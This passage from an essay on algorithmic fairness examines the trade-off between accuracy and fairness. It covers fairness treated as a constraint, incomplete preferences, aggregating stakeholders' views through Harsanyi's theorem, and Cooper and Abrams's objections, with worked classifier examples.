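The accuracy measures would do little to penalize an algorithm that always predicts 50%. Its Brier score is −0.50, and its log score is −0.693, which is better than COMPAS's log score (own calculation). Kinney's conversion of COMPAS ratings to probabilities may be partly responsible, since a rating of 7 need not mean a 70% risk.

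### Fairness as a limit

A weighted sum lets a gain in accuracy offset an increase in bias. Those who see fairness as a constraint reject this trade-off. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) quotes a version of the constraint view from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who assume that policymakers choose a fairness criterion and then want the most useful rule that satisfies it.

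If the scores are known, a sum can imitate a limit. Suppose a website adds 2 points to a classifier's accuracy if its gap is at most 0.05. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a classifier that breaks the limit can never beat one that meets it. (Kinney's utilities must always rise as bias falls, but a very slight slope on each side of the limit would satisfy that requirement.)

The two views differ when the gap is uncertain. An extra percentage point of risk of breaking the limit lowers the website's expected score by 0.02, so an accuracy gain of 0.03 outweighs it. Someone who thinks no gain in accuracy could justify any extra risk must reject expected utility for the overall score. This position is hard to maintain in practice, because a finite test set rarely rules out a violation completely. Requiring, say, at least 95% confidence that the classifier meets the limit is more workable, but it isn't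 an expected-utility rule either, since raising the risk from 4% to 5% makes no difference and raising it from 5% to 6% disqualifies the classifier.

### Values without a single exchange rate

Expected utility also assumes that a person can rank every pair of options. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, drop this assumption, partly because people sometimes cannot decide. With a suitable Pareto principle and a technical condition, they derive a set of weighted sums, and one option is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every sum in the set.

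Suppose a developer is sure that shrinking the gap by 0.10 is worth at least 0.02 of F1 and at most 0.06, but can't be more precise. Classifiers A and B from the first section have F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.80 and gaps of 0.20 and 0.05. Their break-even value is 0.04, which falls within the developer's range, so the developer cannot rank them. If B had an F1 of 0.84, it would be better at every rate in the range, although it still would not dominate A (own calculation). Using a range lets the developer rank more pairs than dominance does, without having to choose a precise rate they can't justify.

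Being unable to rank two classifiers is different from considering them equally good. If A and B were exactly equal, raising A's F1 from 0.860 to 0.861 would make A better, but the developer in this example would still be undecided.

### When stakeholders disagree

Kinney leaves the weights to deliberation within and between people. Kinney's reply to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve no longer works if Harsanyi's theorem is also used to combine the stakeholders' scores into a weighted sum, because stakeholders are real people.

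The scales also cause problems. Suppose one stakeholder would give up 0.02 of F1 to shrink the gap by 0.10, and another would give up 0.07 for the same reduction. We can write their scores in two ways without changing either person's ranking (own calculation).

| First stakeholder | Second stakeholder | Sum | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 − 0.2 × gap | F1 − 0.7 × gap | 2 × F1 − 0.9 × gap | B |
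| 5 × F1 − gap | 1.43 × F1 − gap | 6.43 × F1 − 2 × gap | A |

"Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until the stakeholders agree on a common scale. Mongin discusses Sen's related objection that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem depend on the particular utilities. Mongin proves a version of the theorem in which the same weights apply to every set of utilities, but this requires a further axiom.

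Stakeholders may also disagree about the facts. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and Danan and colleagues note that when beliefs differ, the usual result is an impossibility theorem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces such impossibilities to "spurious unanimity", in which people agree because their differences in values and beliefs cancel out.

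For example, suppose a site's operator cares only about accuracy and an advocacy group cares only about fairness. The present classifier gives each of them a utility of 0.6. On a new platform, a replacement will give one of them a utility of 1 and the other 0, depending on which measure it does well on. The operator is 80% sure that it will be accuracy, and the group is 80% sure that it will be fairness. Both therefore expect a utility of 0.8 and vote for the replacement. If they agreed on the probabilities, at least one of them would expect 0.5 or less and vote against it (own calculation).

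### Objections to the trade-off itself

Cooper and Abrams object to treating accuracy and fairness as competing goals in the first place. They point out that researchers usually write about the "cost of fairness", although the "cost of accuracy" would be just as reasonable. The usual phrase implies that fairness is the goal that needs defending. A weighted sum is neutral on this point, since its ranking of two classifiers doesn't depend on which one is the starting point. FATE and Fairea are less neutral because they measure every change relative to a model without debiasing.

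Like Legast and colleagues, they also warn that biased labels distort accuracy, and they add that the trade-off is then between fairness and past unfairness. If accuracy in the previous section's lending example is measured on the historical labels, a score that subtracts less than 0.5 points of accuracy for each point of the gap ranks the classifier that copies those labels above the one that is always right (own calculation). Kinney's theorem does not rule this out, because it takes the correct labels as given. Cooper and Abrams raise a related problem for bail decisions, where detaining someone may itself make a later arrest more likely.

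They also deny that fairness is the same as equality. Affirmative action, for example, departs from strictly equal treatment to correct for past disadvantage. A utility that always rises as the gap shrinks cannot represent the view that the fair gap is not zero, although a developer could define a measure with a different target.

Cooper and Abrams recommend that researchers state their value judgements as explicitly as their mathematical assumptions, then change them to see whether the conclusions still hold. One of their examples is the proposal to collect more data about disadvantaged groups, which can improve both accuracy and fairness. Many of these groups already face more surveillance than others, so Cooper and Abrams suggest asking how much more would be tolerable. A weighted sum of accuracy and error gaps would reflect only the benefits of the extra data, because it does not include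 surveillance.
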